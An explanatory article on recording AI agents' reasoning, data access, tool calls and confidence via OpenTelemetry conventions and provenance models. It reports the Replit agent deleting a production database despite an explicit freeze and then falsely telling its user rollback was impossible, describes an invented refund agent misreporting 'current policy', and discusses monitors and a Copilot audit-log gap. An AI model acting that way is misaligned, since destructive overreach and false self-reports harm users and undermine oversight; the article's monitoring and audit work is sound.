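# Structured telemetry for AI agent decisions: recording reasoning, data access, tool calls and confidence

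## What it means to observe an agent's decisions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. Because the model picks its own steps, a list of which requests succeeded and which failed leaves out most of what an investigator wants to know, such as what the agent had read when it acted and what reason it gave. Telemetry is the set of records that a running system emits about itself for others to read, live or later. Structured telemetry for agents puts the model's calls, the data it read, its actions, and its stated reasons and confidence into fixed fields that people and software can search.

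In July 2025, a coding agent gave its user a partly false account of its own actions, and the user at first believed the false part. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the app's live production database during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces the agent's messages. An early one stated that the database "appears empty" and that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. When Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database without permission, it said yes and listed causes, including "I panicked instead of thinking". When he asked about rolling the project back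 to an earlier saved state, it wrote that the deletion was irreversible.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's later post: "the rollback did work". Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said that Replit keeps backups and can restore a whole project in one click. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start documentation described rollback as covering database changes. Neon, which supplied the databases behind Replit's checkpoints, had also described the checkpoints as saving code and data.

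The agent's reason for writing otherwise is harder to establish. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* describes an agent that "lied" and tried to conceal what it had done. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". A record of the model's input at that moment would help considerably in deciding between these accounts. Masad's explanation fails if the input included the rollback page, but if the page was absent, ignorance is enough to explain the false statement. The Stack noted, however, that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

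Several widely reported details have the same weakness. The figures of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies come from the agent's own messages, as does the command that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* names as the cause. SaaStr's account repeats the figures and the agent's explanation that it "panicked" on seeing empty query results. All of this may be right, but it comes from an agent that was wrong about rollback in the same episode and that Lemkin had already caught inventing data and reports. In Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Lemkin said that next time he would challenge what the agent told him.

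### The agent loop and its telemetry

An agent's model only produces text. Everything it does to the outside world passes through the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles an input from the user's request, any standing instructions and the history so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a particular function, such as a search, database query or shell command, with particular arguments. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these results as feedback for the model's next decision. It also describes ReAct, a design in which the model writes a "thought" before each action. Text like this that comes before an answer or an action is the model's written reasoning,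 or chain of thought.

The harness handles every tool call, so it can keep a copy of each one without querying the model. The command that emptied Lemkin's database must have gone through software able to store its exact wording and the time.

Engineers usually divide telemetry into logs, metrics and traces. A log entry is a time-stamped record of a single event. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as the average response time or the day's spending on model calls. A trace links all the records of one run, so a reader can see which step led to which. It is made up of spans, each of which records one step's start and end times, its parent step and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, defines common names for many of these fields.

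Ordinary telemetry catches ordinary faults in agents well. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample log from a refund system in which one agent names a field "reason" where the refund service requires "refund reason code". The service rejects the request with an error code, the log shows an ERROR line, and an engineer can fix the mismatch.

An agent can make a bad decision in a run where nothing fails. The same paper describes a medical scheduling agent whose user asks for a new appointment and wants to keep the old one until the new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then cannot find another, yet every tool call returns a success code. In the paper's other example, an expenses agent classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and pays for it, and every span in the trace completes normally. An error code shows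 only whether a function ran. Judging whether running it was a good idea requires knowing what the user asked for, the order of the steps and the content that passed between them. The scheduling agent's mistake is visible from the user's request and the sequence of calls. To catch the expenses agent's mistake, someone has to see the text of the receipt and the category the model chose.

### An invented run, and three kinds of record

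In the invented run below, a customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund on a kettle, and the agent grants it in five steps. The shop's current policy, from 2026, allows refunds for 30 days after delivery.

| Step | What the harness recorded | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up order 4417: kettle, $60, delivered 41 days ago | "I need the delivery date." |
| 2 | Searched company documents for "refund window"; found the 2024 policy and the 2026 policy | "The first result covers this." |
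| 3 | Opened the 2024 policy, which allows refunds for 60 days | "The order is inside the window." |
| 4 | Refunded $60 on order 4417; the payment service returned success | "Eligible under current policy. Confidence: 95%." |
| 5 | Delivered the model's final message; the run ended | "I checked our current policy and have refunded you." |

A trace of this run would have ten spans: one for the whole run, five for the model calls and four for the tool calls. None of the spans records an error, even though the shop paid a refund it did not owe.

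The middle column contains observed records, which are made by software outside the model. They show that the harness gave the model the text of the 2024 policy but not the 2026 one. They do not show that the 60-day rule drove the decision, since the model might have paid any polite customer. Observed records also depend on what the programmer chose to keep. If the harness had stored only the title "Refund policy", without the year, the records would not show that the model received the 2024 policy, which is the fact that explains the mistake.

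The right-hand column contains reported records, which the model wrote about itself. The harness captured the words, so the model certainly produced them, but they may not be true. The phrase "current policy" is false both times it appears. The 95% is also text the model wrote, and nothing in the run ties it to how often such refunds turn out to be correct. The column is still worth keeping because "The first result covers this" is the only clue to why the agent opened the older document, and without it a reviewer would not know where to start.

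Suppose a reviewer, or a second model, reads the trace and adds two remarks to step 3: "used superseded policy" and "took the top search result without comparing dates". These are inferred records, which somebody adds afterwards by interpreting the other records. Anyone can check the first remark against the observed records. The second is a fairly good guess about how the model made its choice, but the trace can't confirm it.

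Some research systems produce guesses of this kind automatically. Watson, for example, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* that this reasoning is inferred and never came from the original agent, and that repeating the reconstruction may give a different result. A database of agent records therefore needs a field for the origin of each entry. Without one, someone searching the database could not tell a tool's output from a reviewer's guess.

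### Before, during and after an action

How useful a record is depends on when it is checked. In the kettle run, the harness could hold the refund request at step 4 and compare the 41 days with the current policy before any money moved. A monitor (software, often another model, that reads an agent's records and flags or blocks actions) could follow the run live and stop it at step 3, when the agent opened a superseded document. An auditor could later search a month of traces for every refund made after an agent read the 2024 policy. The auditor would have the most evidence, including how each case ended, but only after the shop had paid the refunds.

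Wang, Pei and colleagues measured how much this timing matters. They built 32 small tasks in areas such as order processing and incident recovery and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they altered a decision, for instance by making the agent select the wrong order or skip the policy check. Every update to an order left a permanent audit entry, so a change to the wrong order stayed on record even if the agent later corrected the order's final state.

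With no intervention, 25% of the runs ended in the correct state and 50% avoided unsafe operations. When repair began only after a run had finished and failed, 99% ended correctly, but the share that avoided unsafe operations stayed at 50%. When a detector monitored the records during the run and interrupted on a high-confidence fault, that share rose to 87.5%, and runs took an average of 12.5 steps, compared with 16.1 with repair at the end.

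The detector found all 72 faults and raised no false alarms. It is unlikely to be this accurate on faults that arise on their own in a live system, so the 87.5% is probably closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of live performance. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because some actions cannot be undone. The remaining failures also support this explanation, since the harmful action in those runs had become irreversible before the monitor's next checkpoint. This is a reason to hold risky tool calls until they have been checked, although calls that turn out to be harmless would be delayed too.

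### What researchers choose to log

The November 2026 survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues covers 90 studies of agent logs. It compares logging systems by where, what and how they record.

"Where" can mean the whole run, the individual calls to models and tools, or the messages between agents and other components. The kettle trace covers the run and its calls, but it involves no second agent to exchange messages with. "How" can mean using code inside the agent's software or intercepting activity at a boundary, such as a network gateway or the operating system. Most of the systems use code inside the software, which has easy access to the agent's context but misses whatever happens outside that software. Interception captures that activity, but the observer then has to work out which agent and which step caused it.

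Under "what", the authors distinguish five kinds of content:

- execution context, meaning which agent was acting and in what state
- the inputs and results of each operation
- runtime metadata, such as timestamps, token counts and cost
- reasoning, but only where the agent set out a plan or rationale explicitly
- permission information, meaning the rule or grant that determined whether the agent was allowed to act

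Logging systems commonly keep the context, the inputs and results, and the metadata, and less often keep reasoning or permissions, according to a comparison of 16 logging studies. The comparison comes from a set of 90 studies, the rest of which deal with organising or analysing existing logs. Because the 16 are research papers, the finding describes what researchers build, which may differ from what companies store.

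The paper's explanation is still convincing. Code that wraps a tool call can record the arguments and the result without extra work. Reasoning reaches the log only if the model exposes it, and a permission only if someone attaches it to the action it governs.

Missing permissions may be easier to fix than missing reasons, which get most of the attention, because ordinary software already stores permissions as settings and recording them doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. The kettle table doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to pay out $60 without approval. At Replit, by SaaStr's account, the freeze existed only as instructions in the conversation, eleven of them in capital letters, and the platform could not enforce it. The agent also had direct access to the production database, because development and live use shared a single one. Published apps now get their own production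 database, according to Replit's *Development and production*. In July 2025, a permission field on any of the agent's earlier database calls would have contained the words "write access, production". Lemkin, who had assumed the two databases were separate, could have read it days before the deletion.

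## The OpenTelemetry standard for model calls and tool calls

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how programs produce telemetry and send it to the tools that store and display it. It reached graduated status in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source infrastructure, in May 2026. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) ranks it second to Kubernetes in number of contributors.

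OpenTelemetry includes a transport protocol, which lets one company's software send traces to another company's database. Its semantic conventions separately set the names and meanings of the fields. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. If one team stores the length of a call as "tokens_in" and another as "prompt_size", a search for either name misses the other team's calls.

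### How the conventions describe a run

OpenTelemetry records an agent run as a tree of spans. The top span, `invoke_agent`, lasts from the user's request to the final answer. Inside it, each model call gets a `chat` span and each tool call gets an `execute_tool` span. Each span has its own id, its parent's id and a trace id shared by the whole run. Span names include the model or tool, so a reader can follow the example tree in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* from `chat gpt-4o` to `execute_tool web_search` without opening each span.

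Some tools run on another company's server. The conventions now cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, and the harness can send the trace id with its request to the server. Otherwise, Greptime explains, the agent and the server produce separate traces with no link between them.

Each field has a requirement level. Software that follows the conventions always fills in required fields, fills in conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds, and normally fills in recommended fields. It leaves opt-in fields empty until someone turns them on. The table below groups the main fields from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

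| Level | Agent and model-call spans | Tool-call spans |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation (such as `chat`), provider | Operation (`execute_tool`) |
| Conditionally required | Error type if the step failed, conversation id, requested model; on the agent span also the agent's id, name and version | Error type if the call failed |
| Recommended | Input and output token counts, finish reason, model that responded, settings such as temperature | Tool name, type and description, id of the call |
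| Opt-in | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

The standard's required level includes very few attributes. A model-call span that records only the operation and the provider follows the standard if the software had no other information available.

One recommended field records the responding model, which can differ from the requested one. For example, a developer may request gpt-4o and get a response from a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This difference may explain why an agent's behaviour changes overnight when nobody has changed its code. Another recommended field, the finish reason, records why the model stopped producing text, for instance because it had finished, reached a length limit or requested a tool call. Despite its name, it doesn't record why the agent made a choice.

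The tool-call span has no field for the agent or the conversation. To find every refund that one version of an agent issued, an analyst has to follow the parent ids from each refund span up to the agent span. This works as long as the trace is complete.

### Reasons, confidence and evaluations

The conventions have no separate field for an agent's reasons. If the model exposes its written reasoning, the text goes into the output messages. OpenTelemetry's Python helper package has a message type for this called `ReasoningPart`, alongside the type for ordinary text. Because the messages are opt-in, a trace with default settings contains no reasons.

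Version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added a field for the number of output tokens that went into reasoning. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, so the count shows roughly how much the model wrote before it answered, but not what it wrote. Some software omits the count. For example, LLMRails, one of NVIDIA's two engines for applying safety rules to model traffic, does not set the field, according to NVIDIA's documentation.

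The standard has no field for stated confidence either. In the kettle run, "Confidence: 95%" would be part of an output message, and anyone who wanted to compare such figures with outcomes would first have to extract them from the text.

Planning recently got its own kind of span. Boyu Wang lists `plan` among the operations in the 2026 conventions. *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026), a pull request, proposed the operation name and no new fields. A span of that design records how long planning took and whether it failed, and the plan itself stays in the messages.

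Judgements about an agent's output go into a separate record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an evaluation event with the name of the measure, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", a free-text explanation and the id of the response under review. The event attaches to the span being evaluated. A reviewer of the kettle refund could add an event with the name "policy compliance", the label "fail" and the explanation "used superseded policy".

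This is an inferred record, and the event's name separates it from a tool's output. But none of the fields identifies the evaluator. A person, a fixed rule or another model could have produced that "fail", and they deserve different amounts of trust. A team that wants to tell them apart has to add its own field.

### The refund run as a trace

Here is the kettle refund in this format. The ids, times and token counts are invented, and the ids are shorter than real ones. All ten spans have the trace id 9f3c.

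| Span | Parent | Name | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Tokens in | Tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | `invoke_agent shop-support` | 0.0 | 7.2 | 13,300 | 215 |
| b1 | a1 | `chat example-large` | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1,850 | 45 |
| c1 | a1 | `execute_tool look_up_order` | 1.2 | 0.1 | | |
| b2 | a1 | `chat example-large` | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1,990 | 40 |
| c2 | a1 | `execute_tool search_documents` | 2.4 | 0.3 | | |
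| b3 | a1 | `chat example-large` | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2,220 | 38 |
| c3 | a1 | `execute_tool open_document` | 3.7 | 0.2 | | |
| b4 | a1 | `chat example-large` | 3.9 | 1.6 | 3,560 | 62 |
| c4 | a1 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 5.5 | 0.8 | | |
| b5 | a1 | `chat example-large` | 6.3 | 0.9 | 3,680 | 30 |

Span a1 also has the agent's id (agent_17), its version (2026-02-10) and the conversation id (conv_5520). The first four `chat` spans have the finish reason "tool_calls" and the last has "stop". No span has an error type.

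The content capture setting controls the opt-in fields. With capture off, an investigator gets little more than the table above. That is enough to find a slow tool or an expensive model call, and to make a few deductions. For example, the input grew by 1,340 tokens between b3 and b4, and the model's own output accounts for only 38 of them, so `open_document` must have returned about 1,300 tokens of text. The agent read that text just before it issued the refund, but the trace does not show whether it was the 2024 policy, the 2026 policy or another document.

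| Question | Capture off | Capture on |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent version and model ran? | Yes | Yes |
| Did any step fail? | Yes: none did | Yes: none did |
| In what order did the agent call its tools? | Yes | Yes |
| Which order did it refund, and how much? | No | Yes, from the arguments of c4 |
| How long ago had the kettle arrived? | No | Yes, from the result of c1 |
| Which policy did the agent open? | No | Yes, from the arguments and result of c3 |
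| What reason and confidence did it state? | No | Yes, as text in the output of b4 |
| Could it refund $60 without approval? | No | No |

With capture off, the mistaken refund looks the same as a correct one, because every fact that reveals the mistake (41 days, a 60-day limit, a policy from 2024) is in an opt-in field. The conventions' fields for the documents that a search returns are also opt-in.

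### Why content is off by default

An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed software to capture prompts and answers as long as users could turn capture off. Under the later version, software should leave instructions, inputs and outputs out of the telemetry by default, and should offer an option to include them.

Personal data is one reason. People type names, addresses and medical details into chat windows, and telemetry databases are often open to engineers who have no legitimate need to read them. *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a design proposal from the Kubernetes project, which develops a widely used system for running software across many machines, gives an example. An agent tries to send an email containing a social security number and a credit card number, and a gateway blocks it. If the agent's software had captured the tool's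 arguments, the telemetry database would hold a copy of both numbers. The gateway's spans record only the types of data it found and the field that contained them.

Tool arguments and results can also contain passwords and access keys. If an agent reads a configuration file to fix a bug, any credentials in the file appear in the tool's result and in the input of every later model call.

The third reason is volume. The input-messages field contains the whole history that the harness sent to the model, so each `chat` span repeats everything from the spans before it. In the kettle run, the last call's input is 3,680 tokens, but storing the input of all five calls takes 13,300. A run of 100 model calls stores the user's first message 100 times, unless the harness shortens the history.

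OpenTelemetry gives developers three ways to handle the content of model calls and tool calls. The default is not to record it. Developers can also record it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test systems or wherever the storage meets the privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference on the span. The separate store can have its own access rules, so an engineer can investigate a slow tool without having access to customers' messages.

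In the third pattern, the software can call a hook, which is the developer's own code, before it writes anything to the span. The hook receives the instructions and messages and can change them, so it is a good place to redact sensitive data, for example by replacing card numbers with a placeholder. If the software also records the messages on the span, it should use the altered version. The April 2026 text had only a "TODO" in place of an explanation of how to record the reference to the stored content, so each developer had to choose a format.

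The hook also helps with sampling, which means keeping only some traces to save money. Software that decides whether to keep a span when it begins can use only the information available then. The conventions ask for this to include the operation, provider, requested model and server address, none of which predicts a wrong refund. A shop that keeps one trace in ten at random will lose the traces of about nine in ten of its mistakes. But the hook should run whether or not the software keeps the span, so the shop could save every conversation while discarding most traces.

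The default is a problem for investigators because they cannot turn on capture after the event. In the Replit dispute, a trace with default settings would have shown that the model ran, how many tokens it read and that it finished normally, but not whether its input included the page on rollback.

Keeping nothing seems a poor choice for an agent that can spend money or delete data. The separate store addresses most of the privacy objection, though it takes some extra engineering, and a company can limit capture to the tools where mistakes do serious harm. The default is probably right for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

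### Opposite defaults at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs agents for its customers and displays their traces in a dashboard. Its documentation covers two agent frameworks, Think and Flue, that create the standard spans automatically. Think stores messages, tool arguments and tool results only if the developer changes a setting. Flue stores all of these, along with the system instructions and tool definitions, unless the developer turns recording off.

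Two companies could therefore build the same refund agent on the same platform, keep the default settings and end up with very different evidence. The company using Think could not tell which policy its agent had opened, while the one using Flue could, but would also keep every customer's messages, perhaps without having decided to. Flue's default goes against the OpenTelemetry text, although the text only advises against it ("SHOULD NOT") and permits exceptions. Even if a company uses OpenTelemetry, an investigator still needs to know which framework it uses and what its settings were on the day in question.

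Even with recording on, Cloudflare may cut long messages, reasoning, arguments and results to fit a size limit, and it warns that traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation". It keeps traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan. Cloudflare supports exporting them to another storage system, and the shop would need to have done this for an auditor to review a month of refunds.

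### The missing approval fields

Even full capture can't answer the last question in the table, whether the agent could refund $60 without approval. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues in an essay on the conventions that this is because they were written for developers looking for bugs. The agent's id and version identify the software that ran, but an auditor wants to know who authorised it to act and within what limits. The tool-call fields record inputs and outputs but have no field for the policy that permitted the call or the person who approved it. Token counts let an operator work out what a run cost but don't show whether a spending limit was in force.

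On 28 November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of generative-AI fields, had no field for an approval, a permission or a policy decision. The definitions had moved elsewhere by then, so such a field may have been added recently in the new location. The Kubernetes proposal addresses the same gap by offering new fields "where OpenTelemetry does not define attributes for permission enforcement outcomes".

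In its worked example, an agent asks to delete the data of customer 12345 through a gateway that checks permissions. The gateway refuses, and its spans record the action as "deny", the name of the rule set and the rule that decided the outcome. No rule allowed the deletion, so the gateway applied its built-in refusal, which a separate field records. Another field records that the check itself worked, so an auditor can distinguish a refusal from a broken permission system.

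In this example, the agent's own span for the deletion has the status "OK", even though the gateway refused the request. That may be a mistake in the example, but if real software did the same, anyone with only the agent's spans would conclude that the deletion had succeeded.

Kubernetes's fields cover automatic policy checks, not approvals by a person. Cloudflare records those approvals in a `tool_approval` span, which has no matching operation in the OpenTelemetry list. Microsoft's version of OpenTelemetry puts safety filter decisions in a span under the model call or tool call that the filter protects. Semantic conventions are mainly meant to prevent such differences, but there are already three designs for closely related decisions, and a search that works on one company's traces will fail on another's.

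In *Proposal*, GitHub user slovingu8688-beep asked the project to add an event for recording that a system had considered a decision and deliberately not carried it out, and cited the EU AI Act's traceability rules as a reason. In January 2026 the request was still awaiting triage, with no assignee and no reply from a maintainer. The maintainers do not appear to have taken a public position on it. Their silence is weak evidence of opposition, since a busy project leaves many requests unanswered.

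TinyFish's criticism seems right, but the gap is fairly easy to fill. OpenTelemetry lets developers add their own fields, and each tool call can already have an id that an approval record could cite. Recording what the person approved is harder. An entry reading "manager approved call c4" proves little if capture is off, because the amount and order number are in the arguments, which aren't recorded. A useful approval record would need to include those details, or at least a fingerprint of them that an auditor could check against a protected copy.

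### From 2024 to December 2026

OpenTelemetry formed its working group on generative AI in April 2024, with the narrow aim of standardising records of calls to language models. Version 1.27.0 of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* defined only spans and metrics, and advised developers to confine them to limited, non-critical uses. Greptime's history of the later releases shows how the scope widened:

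- 1.37 collected the chat history into three fields, for instructions, input and output, in place of a separate event for each message. It also renamed the provider field.
- 1.38 added the evaluation event and details of tool calls.
- 1.39 added the conventions for MCP.
- 1.40 added a span for document retrieval and counts of cached tokens.
- 1.41 added reasoning tokens and a span for workflows with a predetermined path. It also split the agent span into one version for remote services and one for agents that run inside the caller's own program.

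The project then moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, created in May 2026. Version 1.42.0 of the core conventions, in June, marked the old definitions as moved. According to Boyu Wang, the purpose was to let the AI conventions change on their own schedule. In June, the new repository's front page showed no releases and had only a "TODO" for the schema address, which identifies the version of the conventions a trace follows.

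As of December 2026, the conventions are in use but unfinished. At the end of November, every generative-AI field still current in the core list was labelled "moved". Boyu Wang made the latest dated check of the new repository on 21 August, when the conventions had the status "Development" and no official release. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already sets many of the standard fields, including the conversation id, the model and the tool name, according to documentation from Honeycomb, which sells a tool for reading traces.

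Under the conventions, software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless a user opts in to the new one, so anyone who keeps traces for long can end up with both formats in the same database. The Kubernetes example still uses `gen_ai.system`, which version 1.37 renamed to `gen_ai.provider.name`. An investigator who searches only for the new name would not find that agent's calls.

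## Recording what data an agent read

When content capture is on, the trace of the kettle refund contains the text of the 2024 policy, but only as a string inside a message. The trace doesn't link that string to the document in the company's files, to the 2026 version that replaced it, or to other refunds based on the same text. A provenance record, which shows where a piece of data or a conclusion came from, consists mostly of such links.

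### The W3C PROV model

PROV, a widely used format for provenance, is older than language-model agents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a printed book. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. PROV's agents include people, organisations and ordinary software as well as AI agents.

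Named relations connect the three types:

| Relation | Meaning | Example from the kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | An activity began to use an entity | `open_document` used the stored 2024 policy |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity produced an entity | `issue_refund` produced the refund |
| `wasInformedBy` | One activity used something that another produced | `issue_refund` used a request from the model call |
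| `wasDerivedFrom` | One entity came at least partly from another | The 2026 policy is a revision of the 2024 one |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a role in an activity | The support agent had a role in the refund call |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The support agent is responsible for the final message |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | One agent acted for another | The support agent acted for the shop |

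*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) shows how someone would use these records. A blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures and retrieves the chart's provenance. It shows that one activity combined a government dataset with a list of regions, another drew the chart from the result, and Derek carried out both for a chart company. Betty then has a short list of places to look for the error and knows whom to ask about it.

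PROV treats each version of a document as a separate entity. A policy page that changes over time can also be an entity, with links between the page and its versions. This is essential for the kettle refund, because "the agent read the refund policy" doesn't identify which version it read.

### What PROV-AGENT adds

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended PROV to AI agents used in scientific computing. Some agent frameworks already stored prompts and responses, but kept them apart from the records of simulations and other tasks, so a scientist could not trace which results a bad answer had affected.

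PROV-AGENT makes the AI agent a type of PROV agent and adds two types of activity, tool executions and model invocations. Each model invocation uses a prompt and a model, whose record includes its name, provider and settings. The invocation generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent. A `wasInformedBy` link connects a tool execution to any model invocations it relied on. Prompts and responses are entities like other data, so one query can trace a path from a sensor reading through a prompt to a decision.

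The team built this into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A programmer adds one line above each tool's code and wraps the model. Flowcept then captures the tool's inputs and outputs, the prompt, the response and the model's details, and sends them to a central database while the work is running.

The trial involved a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effect of different control settings on the next layers, and another program scores the options. An agent then asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose one. Each choice feeds into the next, so a single error could spread through a print of thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues list five queries that the resulting graph supports:

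- What is the full history of a decision, back to the first input data?
- For layer 2, what did the agent decide, what scores did it have and what was its reasoning?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision affect later activities?
- Where did wrong data come from, and where did it spread?

Two of these answers need careful reading. The "reasoning" for layer 2 is the text of the model's response, which is a reported record. The query about later effects follows every chain of use and generation to the final layer. If the faulty decision was at layer 2 of 2,000, the query returns all 1,998 later layers, including any that would have been the same without the faulty decision.

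The evaluation is preliminary. The team ran the queries on an imitation of the real workflow because the live connection between sensors and simulation was unfinished. They did not measure how often the queries lead to the true cause of an error. The model's role was narrower than in the kettle run, because it chose among scored options at a fixed point in each cycle. The software recorded only the agent's name and id, although the format can also hold the versions of the model and tools.

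*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) treats PROV-AGENT as a concrete step forward but notes that other learned models, such as classifiers, also steer experiments and may have no prompts to record. *AgentTrails* (2026) instead reconstructs provenance from raw logs after the run. This suits a company that never added capture code, though the reconstructed links are inferred.

### Tracing the refund to an outdated policy

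Here is the kettle refund as a provenance graph, with the latest event at the top. The codes in brackets identify spans from the earlier trace.

```
$60 refund on order 4417
└─ generated by: issue_refund (c4)
   └─ used: refund request
      └─ generated by: model call (b4)
         ├─ used: order record, delivered 41 days ago
         │  └─ generated by: look_up_order (c1)
         ├─ used: search results, titles of both policies
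         │  └─ generated by: search_documents (c2)
         └─ used: policy text, refunds for 60 days
            └─ generated by: open_document (c3)
               └─ used: Refund policy, 2024 version

Refund policy, 2026 version (refunds for 30 days)
└─ revision of: Refund policy, 2024 version
```

The drawing leaves out the customer's message, the standing instructions and the earlier model calls, all of which were also part of the input to b4.

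An investigator traces the refund through the links to model call b4. The input to that call included policy text that `open_document` had read from the 2024 version. The separate revision link shows that a newer version existed, and the refund was wrong under that version.

The harness could record every link in the upper part of the graph by itself. The revision link and the date the 2026 policy took effect have to come from the shop's document system. Without the revision link, the graph leads to a policy that appears to permit the refund.

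An auditor who follows the links in the other direction, from the 2024 policy to the refunds the agent made after reading it, finds refunds that may have been wrong. Customers who asked within 30 days of delivery were entitled to a refund under either version, so the shop overpaid only those who asked between day 31 and day 60. To identify them, the auditor needs the delivery date from each order record as well as the policy version.

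### Fields for data access

A team can answer most of these questions without a full PROV graph. Recording the following fields for each access would be enough to build one later.

| Field | Purpose | Kettle run, step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Shows which system held the data | Company documents |
| Document or row identifier | Finds the exact item and every other run that read it | refund-policy |
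| Version | Recovers the content as it was at the time | 2024 |
| Query | Shows how the agent came across the item | "refund window" |
| Sensitivity label | Lets an auditor search for access to confidential data | Internal |
| Access identity | Shows whose permissions applied | agent_17, for the shop |
| Operation | Separates reading from creating or changing data | Read |

It is easy to forget to record a document's version. If staff later edit a policy page in place, its identifier stays the same, so an investigator who follows it months later sees the edited text instead of what the agent read. Recording a version number solves this if the document system keeps old versions. Otherwise, the harness can store a copy of the text, or a fingerprint that would at least show whether the text had changed.

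When an agent works for many people through one shared account, the access identity should include both the account and the person the agent is acting for. An entry with only the account name would show that the agent opened a salary file, but not which employee had asked it to. PROV's `actedOnBehalfOf` relation can record that person. Recording the operation, such as whether the agent read or changed the data, matters partly because agents read each other's work. If one agent rewrites the refund policy, the next may treat the new text as official.

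OpenTelemetry covers some of these fields in its `retrieval` span, which describes a search of a document collection or database. The span must include the operation name and, where it applies, the data source's identifier. The query and the returned documents are opt-in. Each document entry should have at least an id and a relevance score. For the kettle search, the entries would cover both policies, and their scores might explain why the 2024 version came first.

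The span has no standard field for a document's version, its sensitivity label or the identity used to access it. The data source identifier should match the name used in the AI system, which may differ from the database's own name, so an investigator may need a list that maps one to the other. The span records the documents the search returned, which may include some the model never read. Some harnesses put every returned document into the model's input, while others pass on only the titles and let the model choose which to open.

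Microsoft's audit log for Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, has more detail on access. According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry lists the resources Copilot accessed, with an identifier, location, name, file type, sensitivity label and action (such as read, create or modify). It also records whether the access succeeded and, if not, which policy blocked it. Other fields identify the user, the agent and the agent's version. The published list of common fields doesn't include the document's version or the search query, so the log would be better at showing who opened the refund policy than which text they saw.

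### The gap in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without a matching entry in the audit log. He writes in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that this could happen by accident or on purpose. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

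Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported that the records again included details of the files that Copilot had used from SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service. Microsoft declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, first because customers did not need to act and later because the flaw was not "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem. Heise's *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft had not informed affected customers or the public.

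Korman's objection to the silence seems right, because correcting new records does not fill the gaps in old ones. He warned that any organisation that had used Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log. A company could have relied on such a log to show that nobody had opened a particular file.

Copilot could evidently read a file without completing the step that wrote the audit entry. It would be safer for the software that provides the file to write the entry first and withhold the file if the write fails.

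### Availability, exposure and influence

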